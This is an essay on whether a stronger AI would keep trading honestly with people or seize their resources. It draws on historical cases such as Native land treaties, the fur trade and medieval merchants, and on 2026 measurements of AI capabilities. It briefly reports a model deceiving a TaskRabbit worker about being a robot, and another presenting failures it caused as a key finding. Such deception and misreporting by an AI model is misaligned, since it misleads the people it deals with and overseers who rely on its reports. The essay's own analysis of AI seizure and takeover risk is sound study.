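Anderson and McChesney (1994), in *Raid or Trade?*, ask why the United States went from buying Native land to fighting for it. Benson (2006), in *Intertribal Conflict on the Great Plains*, applies their model to wars among Native nations, comparing the losses from fighting with the resources needed to negotiate. A settlement avoids the losses from fighting, as in the model of war that Goldstein applies to AI, but here negotiating also uses up some of both sides' resources.

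Suppose a war would cost settlers 30 and a Native nation 20, and negotiating would cost each side 5. A settlement would save them 40 in total. If a distant government pays all but 2 of the settlers' war costs, the saving falls to 12, and a little overconfidence on both sides is enough to start a war.

The data fit this pattern. According to Reason's *The War-Treaty Ratio*, treaties far outnumbered battles in every decade from 1790 to 1840. Battles outnumbered treaties over the next three decades, and after the Civil War battles increased sharply while treaties ceased. The International Center for Law & Economics puts the turning point nearer 1830 in its summary of the article.

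Anderson and McChesney give much of the blame to the standing army. Early settlers who wanted Native land usually had to fight for it themselves or rely on a local militia. In 1792 Thomas Jefferson wrote that a war over a few illegal settlements would cost other Americans a thousand times what the settlements were worth. The army that grew out of the Mexican War and the Civil War moved the cost of fighting from settlers to taxpayers. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* quotes a passage saying that such an army also "creates a class of professional soldiers whose personal welfare increases with warfare".

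In the honesty condition, easier fighting means a larger D. Human trade value, v, plays almost no part in this model, because a nation sells a piece of land only once. So the treaty record is decent evidence that a strong party buys land while it is hard to seize and seizes it when that becomes easy, but much weaker evidence about whether the prospect of future trade held anyone back.

Other things were changing too. Anderson and McChesney suspected that western nations' property rights were less clearly defined, which would have made negotiation harder. Military power also shifted even without a federal army. Benson notes that horses reached the Plains nations at different times, giving early adopters such as the Apache an advantage over their neighbors in hunting and war.

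A treaty could also be an unfair purchase. Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo (2020), in *Game-Theoretic Analyses of US Settlement Allowing for Coercion and Activism*, reject the choice between raiding and trading as too simple. In their model, settlers first choose how much violence to use, which can include driving away game and spreading disease. The Native nation then decides how hard to resist, and the settlers make an offer after that. The settlers use violence even when they end up buying, because it lowers the price.

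For example, suppose a nation values its land at 100 and has a 60% chance of keeping it in a war. Leaving aside the cost of fighting, it will refuse any offer below 60. If settlers first weaken the nation until that chance is 20%, it will accept 20.

In 1803 the Kaskaskia and related tribes of Illinois gave up 8.9 million acres in a treaty that described them as reduced to a very small number. *The elasticity of force*, a Montana State University thesis, links the prices in such treaties to military strength. The political scientist Arthur Spirling analyzed the wording of agreements from 1784 to 1911 and found that their terms grew harsher over the nineteenth century. If an AI keeps signing contracts with people, that won't by itself show it is treating them well.

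### Who gave up on the fur trade

The fur trade is a better test of trade value, because Native hunters sold furs to the same companies year after year. Gilman, writing for the Minnesota Historical Society in 1970, found that records from the Upper Mississippi don't fit the usual story, in which the animals ran out and the hunters lost their importance. The American Fur Company's regional branch shipped 293,288 pelts in 1836. In 1870, the leading dealer in St. Paul shipped 847,788, probably from a wider area. Muskrats made up about 95% of both totals.

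The fur trade therefore survived, but Native hunters lost their place in it. Gilman writes that as lumber and mining became more profitable, the government came under pressure to open the land. It bought out the fur traders through its treaties with Native nations. The traders persuaded or coerced their Native suppliers into signing, and in return received direct payments and a large part of the money meant for the nations. Henry Sibley, the company's chief agent in the area, profited greatly and left the business in 1854.

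This case is about the closest historical match to the honesty condition. The traders had a profitable relationship that they expected to shrink, and they accepted a large one-time payment to end it.

The Minnesota Historical Society's *Confronting the Americans* gives a seemingly conflicting account, in which the region's fur trade had fallen dramatically by the 1840s. It attributes the decline to changing fashions and cheaper hat materials, but also to treaties that reduced Dakota and Ojibwe hunting grounds. The two accounts differ partly because Gilman counts pelts from all sources. In both, the loss of land was itself a reason that Native trade lost value. Many Dakota and Ojibwe people had come to depend on the trade, and they gave up more land to pay debts that traders said they owed. The fall in v therefore did not simply come first and cause the seizures.

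One episode comes closer to isolating the effect of competition. In 1833 the Hudson's Bay Company agreed to pay the American Fur Company £300 a year to abandon its posts along part of the Canadian border. With its rival gone from the area, the American company raised prices for the Ojibwe and cut back their credit. It also stopped the gifts of tobacco and ammunition it had handed out for fifteen years. Nothing suggests that Ojibwe furs had become less valuable that year, but the Ojibwe had lost the option of selling to someone else. In Thompson's model, people's option to move to a rival is what restrains an AI that skims from them.

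The people who wanted the land were often not the people who had been trading. Illinois State University quotes the historian John Reda as saying that the settlers who reached Illinois in the late 1700s wanted to farm commercially and didn't care about furs or trade with Native Americans. These settlers lost almost no trade by seizing land. The traders stood to lose more, but the fur companies mostly preferred to be bought out. People could face the same problem with AI. One system might still profit from hiring them while another had a use for their land, and the first would protect them only if it could stop the second and doing so was worth the effort.

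Demand for land seems to explain more than trade value does. The Cherokee in Georgia had productive farms, but the farms and the discovery of gold made their land more attractive, and the army forced them west in 1838. The government also wanted Native communities in Michigan to leave while the fur trade there was fading, but only 651 of roughly 8,000 people went. By 1850 about 6,000 were living on reservations or on land they had bought at public sales, partly with savings from treaty payments. Farmers were less interested in that land than in Georgia's. Two cases can't settle the matter, and Michigan's Native communities later lost much of their land to fraud and unpaid taxes. Still, both cases fit Barnett's point that a party with little use for what others own has less reason to take it.

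Promises to be fulfilled later tended to fail. In 1851 the Santee Sioux in Minnesota sold 24 million acres for $1,410,000, or about 6 cents an acre. *The Not-So-Wild, Wild West* recounts that the government failed to pay as agreed, and that after a crop failure in 1862 the hungry Santee went to war to get their land back. They lost the war. In California, federal agents signed 18 treaties in the early 1850s that would have left Native nations about 8.5 million acres, but the Senate rejected all of them. One of California's senators explained that miners would invade the reservations as soon as digging there became profitable, and that the whole army couldn't keep them out.

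These cases carry over to AI in some respects. A stronger party kept growing stronger, wanted resources that it could use without their owners, and broke promises when nobody could enforce them. But epidemics had killed a large part of the Native population, and many settlers believed that Native people were inferior and that settlers had a right to the land. An AI might not hold such beliefs. There might also be nobody on the AI's side who objects, as some Americans objected to removal. In Pardini and Espinola-Arredondo's model, settlers use less violence and pay more when outside support makes resistance easier, which suggests that humans would fare worse without such allies.

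### Sellers who kept nothing worth stealing

Weaker parties have sometimes managed to trade with people who could easily have robbed them. In *Trading With Bandits*, Leeson (2007) describes how villagers in west central Africa did this. *African Political Economy* dates the case to roughly 1850 to 1910. Middlemen traveled inland to collect goods such as ivory and rubber for European exporters on the Angolan coast. Their armed caravans were often stronger than the villages they visited.

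The villagers protected themselves by keeping little on hand. A caravan that came to plunder would find almost nothing after a long journey, and to get any ivory or rubber it had to leave cloth or other goods on credit and return later for payment. Refusing to deal with a caravan that had robbed them would not have prevented a second robbery, because the villagers lived in one place and the caravan could come back whenever it liked.

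Credit gave the middlemen less to gain from violence, because a middleman who killed or drove away villagers who owed him ivory would lose the ivory. The middlemen's strength, which had made them dangerous, also gave the villagers a reason to repay. Villages also demanded tribute from visiting traders, which compensated the villages for the risk of dealing with them.

This corresponds in practice to the advance payments in Thompson's model. It worked even without a court that both sides recognized, because the goods didn't exist until someone chose to hunt or gather them. Many human services would also not exist until someone chose to provide them, unlike land or buildings.

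As in the model, keeping no surplus protected people only if they were also free to refuse to work. In the neighboring Congo Free State, King Leopold II's agents wanted rubber from villagers who had none in store. They took hostages and held them until the villagers brought it in, as the British consul Roger Casement documented in a report published in 1904. An AI with enough robots or armed helpers might also be able to stay in an area and force people to produce what it wanted, though forced labor would be worth the effort only while the AI still needed human work.

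### Merchants who retaliated together

The villagers protected themselves one deal at a time, but medieval merchants relied more on each other. In *Reputation and Coalitions in Medieval Trade* (1989), the economist Avner Greif studied the Maghribi traders, Jewish merchants who did business around the Mediterranean in the eleventh century. They sent goods to agents in distant ports, who could easily underreport the sale price and keep the difference. Courts were slow and often could not find out what had happened.

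Greif argues from the merchants' surviving letters that they hired agents from within the group and that all of them refused to hire anyone who had cheated a member. In one case he describes, merchants as far away as Sicily stopped dealing with an agent in Jerusalem who was accused of embezzlement. They dealt with him again after he compensated the victim.

The merchants had a selfish reason to join the boycott. An agent with a good name has future work from many merchants to lose, so a modest commission is enough to keep him honest. A known cheat has no such work to lose because the other merchants shun him, so anyone who hired him would have to pay him more to keep him honest. This is one reason partners who feel safe might shun an offender even if they don't sympathize with the victim.

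Jeremy Edwards and Sheilagh Ogilvie disputed this account in 2012, arguing that the traders made considerable use of courts and dealt with outsiders too. Greif defended his reading of the letters. Even on his account, the arrangement protected members, so people would benefit from a similar one among AIs only if the AIs counted them as members. The Maghribis' arrangement also didn't protect them from governments. Greif writes that Egypt's rulers forced them out of trade toward the end of the twelfth century.

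Greif, Paul Milgrom and Barry Weingast modeled how a medieval city's government treated foreign merchants in *Coordination, Commitment, and Enforcement* (1994). The city made money by taxing the merchants, but it could also seize their goods or fail to protect them from its own citizens. The model shows why the threat of losing future trade might not deter this, even in a city with a lot of trade. When trade is at its most efficient level, the last merchant to arrive adds almost nothing to the city's net income, so the city loses almost nothing by robbing him.

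Suppose a city earns 500 a year from 100 merchants, but the hundredth adds only 1. Robbing him costs the city 1 a year if he alone stays away, but 500 if all the merchants do. Merchants therefore needed an organization that could call a boycott and stop its members from breaking it. Members were tempted to break it because goods became scarce in the boycotted city and fetched high prices.

German merchants embargoed Bruges several times. When they did so in 1358, the Hanseatic League of trading towns threatened to expel any town or merchant that broke the embargo. Bruges tried to tempt some towns away with special privileges, but by 1360 it had come to terms.

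The argument about the last merchant applies well to human workers. In a world with billions of people and cheap computing, an AI might barely notice the loss of any one person's work. If people formed a guild and all stopped dealing with an AI that robbed any of them, the AI would lose everyone's trade instead of only the victim's. But the guild couldn't withhold more than the value of all human trade, so if an AI would gain more than that by robbing everyone at once, the guild would give it no reason to hold back. The German merchants could also sail away with their goods, which people can't do with land.

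### What Kenyan roses show about the honesty condition

Historians can rarely observe both the gain from cheating and what a relationship was worth. Rocco Macchiavello and Ameet Morjaria estimated both in *The Value of Relationships* (2015), a study of Kenyan growers who sell roses directly to foreign buyers. No court could realistically enforce the agreements between them, and growers could always send their roses to the Dutch flower auctions instead.

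Auction prices rise predictably at certain times of year, while prices between regular partners stay fairly stable. If a grower has promised 10,000 roses at 15 cents each in a week when the auction would pay 25 cents, keeping the promise costs the grower $1,000. A grower who considers only profit and keeps it anyway must expect at least $1,000 in future gains from the relationship. That amount is therefore the minimum value of the left side of the honesty condition. Using this measure, Macchiavello and Morjaria found that relationships became more valuable as they got older.

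Violence after Kenya's election in December 2007 kept many workers away from farms in some regions. Growers there couldn't keep every promise and had to decide which buyers to serve. Their reliability rose with the age of the relationship up to a point and then fell, and they made the greatest effort for buyers they had known for a moderate time. If the value of the relationship were all that mattered, they should have put the buyers they had known longest first.

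Macchiavello and Morjaria explain this with reputation. A new relationship isn't worth much yet. In a middle-aged one, the buyer is still forming an opinion of the grower, so a delivery made under difficult conditions strongly affects it. A long-standing buyer has already formed that opinion, and one missed shipment changes it little. This matches the theory, in which a single lapse does the least damage to the strongest reputation.

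This is good evidence that businesses weigh future trade against immediate gains roughly as the theory says, and it would apply most directly to an AI deciding whether to fill an order or pay a bill. It doesn't test a permanent decline in trade, since both sides expected the violence to end and trade to recover. It also doesn't test seizure, since a grower could not have gained anything by seizing the buyer's company.

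### When peace outlasts the trade

The evidence so far suggests that protection ends when trade does. Saumitra Jha found an exception in *Trade, Institutions, and Ethnic Tolerance* (2013), a study of Hindus and Muslims in South Asian towns. In the Middle Ages, Muslim merchants had an advantage in trade across the Indian Ocean, helped by networks built around the pilgrimage to Mecca. Hindus in port towns gained from this trade and could neither copy nor seize the networks.

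European powers broke the Muslim merchants' dominance of overseas trade in the sixteenth and seventeenth centuries. Yet between 1850 and 1950, the medieval ports were about five times less prone to Hindu–Muslim riots than comparable towns, despite having more mixed populations. Between 1950 and 1995, they were still half as prone. Ports might have been more peaceful for other reasons, so Jha also used the location of medieval natural harbors, many of which have since silted up, to help separate the effect of trade from that of a town's later fortunes.

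Jha attributes the lasting peace to local organizations and customs that developed to support trade between the two groups and continued to shape people's occupations after their original purpose had gone. This is encouraging for Salib's idea of using the early years of trade with AI to shape what comes later.

In the original trade, however, Hindus couldn't replace what Muslim merchants offered. Human work may be easier to replace, because AI developers are trying to reproduce human skills. Neither Hindus nor Muslims could easily have overpowered the other group across the whole region. People also pass customs on to their children over centuries, while a developer can replace an AI with a system that has never followed those customs.

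Jha and Moses Shayo tested a more direct link between money and peace in *Valuing Peace* (2019). Before Israel's 2015 election, they gave randomly chosen voters Israeli or Palestinian financial assets, or money to buy such assets, and encouraged them to trade for up to seven weeks. These voters became more likely than a control group to vote for parties that supported the peace process. Direct self-interest doesn't explain the change, because no single vote could noticeably affect the value of a voter's assets. The voters who took part in trading had become more aware of the economic risks of conflict and less opposed to concessions.

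The study applies more to humans than to AI. Owning a stake in an economy that includes AI might make voters more willing to compromise with AI. An AI that already understood the consequences of a conflict would learn nothing from holding a few shares. A large stake could still give it something to lose, but only if war would destroy the stake's value and the AI couldn't seize the assets behind it.

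### Horses, pensioners and landowners

Horses show what can happen when a partner's usefulness is almost its only protection. The United States had about 26.5 million horses and mules in 1915 and about 3 million in 1960, according to Emily Kilby's 2007 review, which draws on Department of Agriculture data. In *A Farewell to Alms* (2007), the economic historian Gregory Clark reports that the number of working horses in England fell from 3.25 million in 1901 to under 2 million in 1924. Clark points out that there was always some wage at which all the horses could have kept their jobs, but it was too low to pay for their feed. Owners bred fewer horses and sent many to slaughter.

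The number of horses in America later recovered. The American Horse Council counted 9.2 million in 2005, most of them kept for recreation, showing and racing. Many horses now live well because people enjoy them, which is closer to an AI caring about humans than to an AI needing human work.

Horses owned nothing and couldn't bargain, so the comparison with people fits best if an AI already owns the people, as in the slavery case Thompson considers.

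People who own property can do far better. Retired people sell no labor, yet they hold a large share of the wealth in rich countries, and younger workers don't take it from them. Courts protect their property, they vote, and most workers expect to grow old and want the same rules to apply to them. AIs that expected newer systems to overtake them might reason similarly, although they will never become humans, as workers become retirees.

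Cheap imported grain cut the rents of Britain's great landowners from the 1870s on, and they gradually lost their hold on politics. Parliament raised taxes on large estates, and many families sold land to pay them, but it didn't confiscate the estates outright. In Russia, a new government abolished landowners' property rights without compensation in 1917. Britain's landowners had also lost much of their importance, but richer and more powerful people still relied on the same legal system to protect their own property.

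Barnett expects AIs to extend that protection to humans. It depends on the stronger party being unable or unwilling to make an exception for one group. The Supreme Court ruled in 1832 that Georgia's laws had no force in Cherokee territory, but the army removed the Cherokee six years later.

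## What AI systems still need from people in 2026

If AI systems needed a lot from people, people would depend less on the goodwill of courts or other AIs. Today people supply AI systems with work, physical resources (such as chips, energy and land) and permission, which includes the legal standing to own things and sign contracts. Researchers have measured AI's need for human work much better than its need for the other two. But no AI yet trades on its own account, so nobody can observe human trade value, v, directly. The closest substitute is how much worse an AI's results would be without human help.

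### How much models can do alone

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, times skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software. It then estimates a model's *time horizon*, the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a two-hour horizon succeeds about half the time on tasks that take a person two hours, though it usually works several times faster.

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty et al., 2026) reports that the best public models now have time horizons of up to 27 hours, and that horizons double about every 3.6 months, which is roughly a tenfold increase per year. The two middle figures in the table come from *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026).

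| Date of METR's estimate | Best model measured | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | Best public model | About 1 hour |
| December 2025 | Claude Opus 4.5 | About 5 hours |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | About 12 hours |
| November 2026 | Best public models | Up to 27 hours |

The February estimate was very uncertain, with a range of 5 to 66 hours, because the model could already do most of METR's tasks. METR used harder tasks in November, so the slower rise between the last two rows may not reflect a real slowdown.

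The doubling time of AI time horizons is better established than the horizons themselves. ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalyzed METR's data in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10%, while a plausible error in the human times could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder tasks, and this bias, which could affect the doubling time, remains untested.

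A 27-hour horizon doesn't mean a model can replace an employee for 27 hours. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains that the people timed on each task know as little about it as a new hire would, so an experienced employee would be faster. The tasks also come with clear instructions and automatic scoring, which most jobs lack. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that progress had sped up on three of four measures, but those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and train models on the results.

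### Where people still make a difference

AI wrote 50% of Google's new code in fall 2025 and 75% in April 2026, with engineers approving it, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026). Yet Google DeepMind's October safety report on its model *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) found that about 88% of code changes still needed a human to steer or contribute. It also found no significant speedup in the lab's AI research as a whole.

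The 88% figure is good evidence that people remain involved in nearly all of this work, but it doesn't measure how much their involvement is worth. The minute an engineer spends telling an AI what to build could be worth a great deal or almost nothing, depending on what the AI would have built otherwise.

In late November, DeepMind's chief, Koray Kavukcuoglu, said AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's progress (The News International, *Google DeepMind chief credits AI betterment for faster Gemini releases*, 2026). Both his claim and the October finding could be true. If progress would otherwise have slowed, AI could be contributing a lot while the overall pace stays the same.

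The evidence from Anthropic is harder to judge. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that a METR study found AI might be doubling the pace of AI progress there. But METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, and that much of it had several plausible interpretations.

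Faster progress also doesn't mean people have become dispensable. In METR's pilot experiment, *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), people tried to make a training script run faster. With the newer model Fable 5, they needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, so each hour of human work accomplished more. Measuring how much the person added would require comparing a person working with Fable 5 to Fable 5 working alone.

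The research group Epoch AI came closer to that comparison by giving models its own staff's work, such as planning research projects and designing graphics. In October, *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reported that the two best models met 65% of the requirements on average. The work on every task would still have needed revision or been rejected. In one experiment, GPT-6 Astra set a limit so low that 22% of runs couldn't return any answer, then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

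Three weeks later, *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reported that none of six models met Epoch's standard for employees on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, no better than its predecessor in October. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, up from 65% for Fable 5.1, though changes in the tasks or the grading could explain some of the increase.

Even at 82%, someone has to find and fix the mistakes. Once a model reliably meets the full standard, Epoch can hand over the task, so the value of human work on it may drop suddenly. This has already happened with basic charts, which Fable 5.1 usually gets right on the first try. If human work on thousands of tasks lost value at different times, v would decline gradually, which is the pattern that makes honesty hardest to sustain.

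Checking AI's work could become more valuable for a while. Suppose each faulty piece of work costs $100 and a reviewer catches every fault. If the AI gets half its work wrong, review is worth $50 per piece. If the error rate falls to 5%, review is worth only $5 per piece, but if the AI also produces 20 times as much, the total value of review doubles. *AI agents are great at writing new code* (Hale, 2026) describes human review as the next bottleneck in software. Human review will remain a bottleneck only while people are better reviewers than AI, and for now they often are. Hong found, for example, that models preferred their own output to better human work.

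Models are improving at judgment too. METR asked them to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the results useful, according to Newsroom America. But METR rates the newest models "borderline above the bar" on this kind of work, and a year ago the best were "clearly below" it.

### What people own and what they permit

An AI that could do every human job would still need chips, electricity to power them and somewhere to put them. These things stay useful to it as AI improves, and a more capable AI can do more with each chip. However, the supply of chips is growing quickly. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026) report in *The Epoch Brief* that the computing capacity added each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold per year since 2024, and that 72% of the world's AI computing power since 2022 has gone to the United States.

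Most people own none of the chips that AI systems need. If an AI cheated a farmer in Kenya, it would lose access to chips only if the chip owners, or governments with power over those owners, chose to act on the farmer's behalf. The owners might prefer keeping the AI as a good customer to defending the farmer, just as the fur companies preferred a buyout to defending their Native suppliers.

Selling resources also differs from selling work, because a landowner can sell an acre only once, while someone who sells an hour of work today can sell another tomorrow. If an AI bought a tenth of the land it wanted each year, it would have no more to buy after ten years. Everyone could foresee that date, so cooperation that depended on land sales alone could break down from the start.

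A landlord would receive regular payments, but couldn't make a stronger tenant pay without something else to withhold, such as electricity. Owners of a chip factory would be in a somewhat better position because chips wear out and newer ones outperform them, so an AI would have to keep buying chips every year until it could run a factory itself.

AI systems need people for legal permission to act. An AI can't own property or sue, so a person or company has to open a bank account or sign a lease for it. An AI could become better than people at every task and still need a person or company to do this, as long as banks and courts required it.

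Suppose access to markets is worth 100 a year to an AI, and a company sells it the signature it needs for 1. The AI gains 99 a year, which could be a strong reason to behave well. But if another company would sign for it the day after it cheated, it would lose almost nothing by cheating. Requiring human permission therefore protects people only if they can withdraw that permission together, which is easier for a government than for thousands of competing firms.

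An AI that must renew its license each year has something to lose by dealing dishonestly. Permanent rights remove that incentive, which is a drawback of Salib and Goldstein's proposal to let AIs own property, though they suggest making some rights conditional. Any permission loses its value once an AI can take what it wants without asking.

### When the buyer is an AI

AI systems have occasionally hired people, but in the best-known cases they did so on someone else's behalf. In safety tests of GPT-4 that OpenAI described in 2023, the model got a worker on the odd-jobs site TaskRabbit to solve a puzzle designed to keep bots out. When the worker asked whether it was a robot, the model claimed to have a vision impairment. Researchers set up the test and supplied the money.

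In 2025, Claude ran a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office as part of the company's Project Vend. Under its instructions, staff from a partner company, Andon Labs, would do physical work such as restocking for an hourly fee. The two companies gave Claude the goal of making a profit and supplied the starting money.

These cases show that an AI can explain a job to a person and get it done, so the difficulty of dealing with people need not prevent trade. They are weak evidence about v, because neither AI was spending its own money on goals it had chosen. The TaskRabbit case shows that a model can deceive someone it needs, but it was a single exchange with a stranger, and the model had no future trade to protect.

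People, and the firms and governments they run, still pay for nearly all human work, so wages only indirectly measure what an independent AI would gain from that work. A hospital may pay a nurse $50 an hour because patients want a human nurse and the law requires a licensed one. An AI with no patients would have no use for the nurse, but it might value an electrician far more than today's employers do.

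Wages can also fall while v rises, because an AI gains more from the same work when it pays less for it.

### Narayanan's case that people will keep a role

Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, expects AI to change jobs radically without making people unnecessary. In his July keynote to machine learning researchers, *What will be left for us to work on?* (Narayanan, 2026), he compares AI to electricity. He thinks AI could transform society as much as the industrial revolution did, but that a new ability in the lab affects the economy only as people build products around it and change how they work. He therefore doesn't expect any single lab achievement to suddenly put everyone out of work.

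He argues that people should build skills that complement AI, including judgment, taste and initiative. People who expect AI to replace them have a reason to accumulate wealth instead, before their skills lose value. But he thinks they will have missed an exceptional chance to learn if AI turns out to amplify human abilities. He also wants people to set clear limits on what AI is allowed to do, which would preserve some human roles even where AI could do the work.

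The results from Epoch and METR partly support him. Models are weakest at the open-ended work that he expects people to keep doing. A tenfold yearly increase in their time horizons also has not led to a tenfold increase in how much of Epoch's work they can take over. But his reassurance holds only if these gaps last, and they are narrowing. Adoption can also be quick, at least in software, where AI's share of Google's new code rose by half in about six months.

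Narayanan says his framework holds unless something such as self-improving AI breaks the pattern. He takes that possibility seriously but isn't very worried about it. Kavukcuoglu's statement suggests that AI already plays some part in improving itself.

Narayanan's argument also concerns jobs in an economy that people run, rather than what an independent AI would need from people. v could stay substantial if he is right that human skills will keep complementing AI. But if people keep their roles mainly because other people insist on it, v could approach zero while most people still have jobs.

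### Which numbers would show a decline

The most useful data would compare people working with AI to the same AI working alone, on the same tasks, each time a better model came out. Suppose an AI produces work worth 100 alone and 140 with human help. A year later, the figures are 200 and 230. Output has grown, but human help adds 30 instead of 40, so g, the share of human trade value that survives the year, is 0.75. If that rate continued, then at a yearly discount factor of 0.95, all future trade would be worth about two and a half times the current year's trade, compared with 19 times if v held steady.

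The tasks would have to include physical and judgment-heavy work, because v could collapse in a series limited to software while AI still depended on people for much else. They would also have to include new kinds of work as people took them up, or the series would miss any value human labor gained there.

Once AI agents spend money of their own, their payments to people would be more direct evidence of what they still need from people. Records of these payments should separate repeated purchases of work from one-time purchases of land and equipment. Otherwise, a rush to buy land could make human trade look healthy just as people were running out of things to sell.

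DeepMind's 88% is a single measurement so far. If the lab repeated the measurement with the same definition and tested how much worse the changes would have been without human help, it could start to estimate g for one kind of work.
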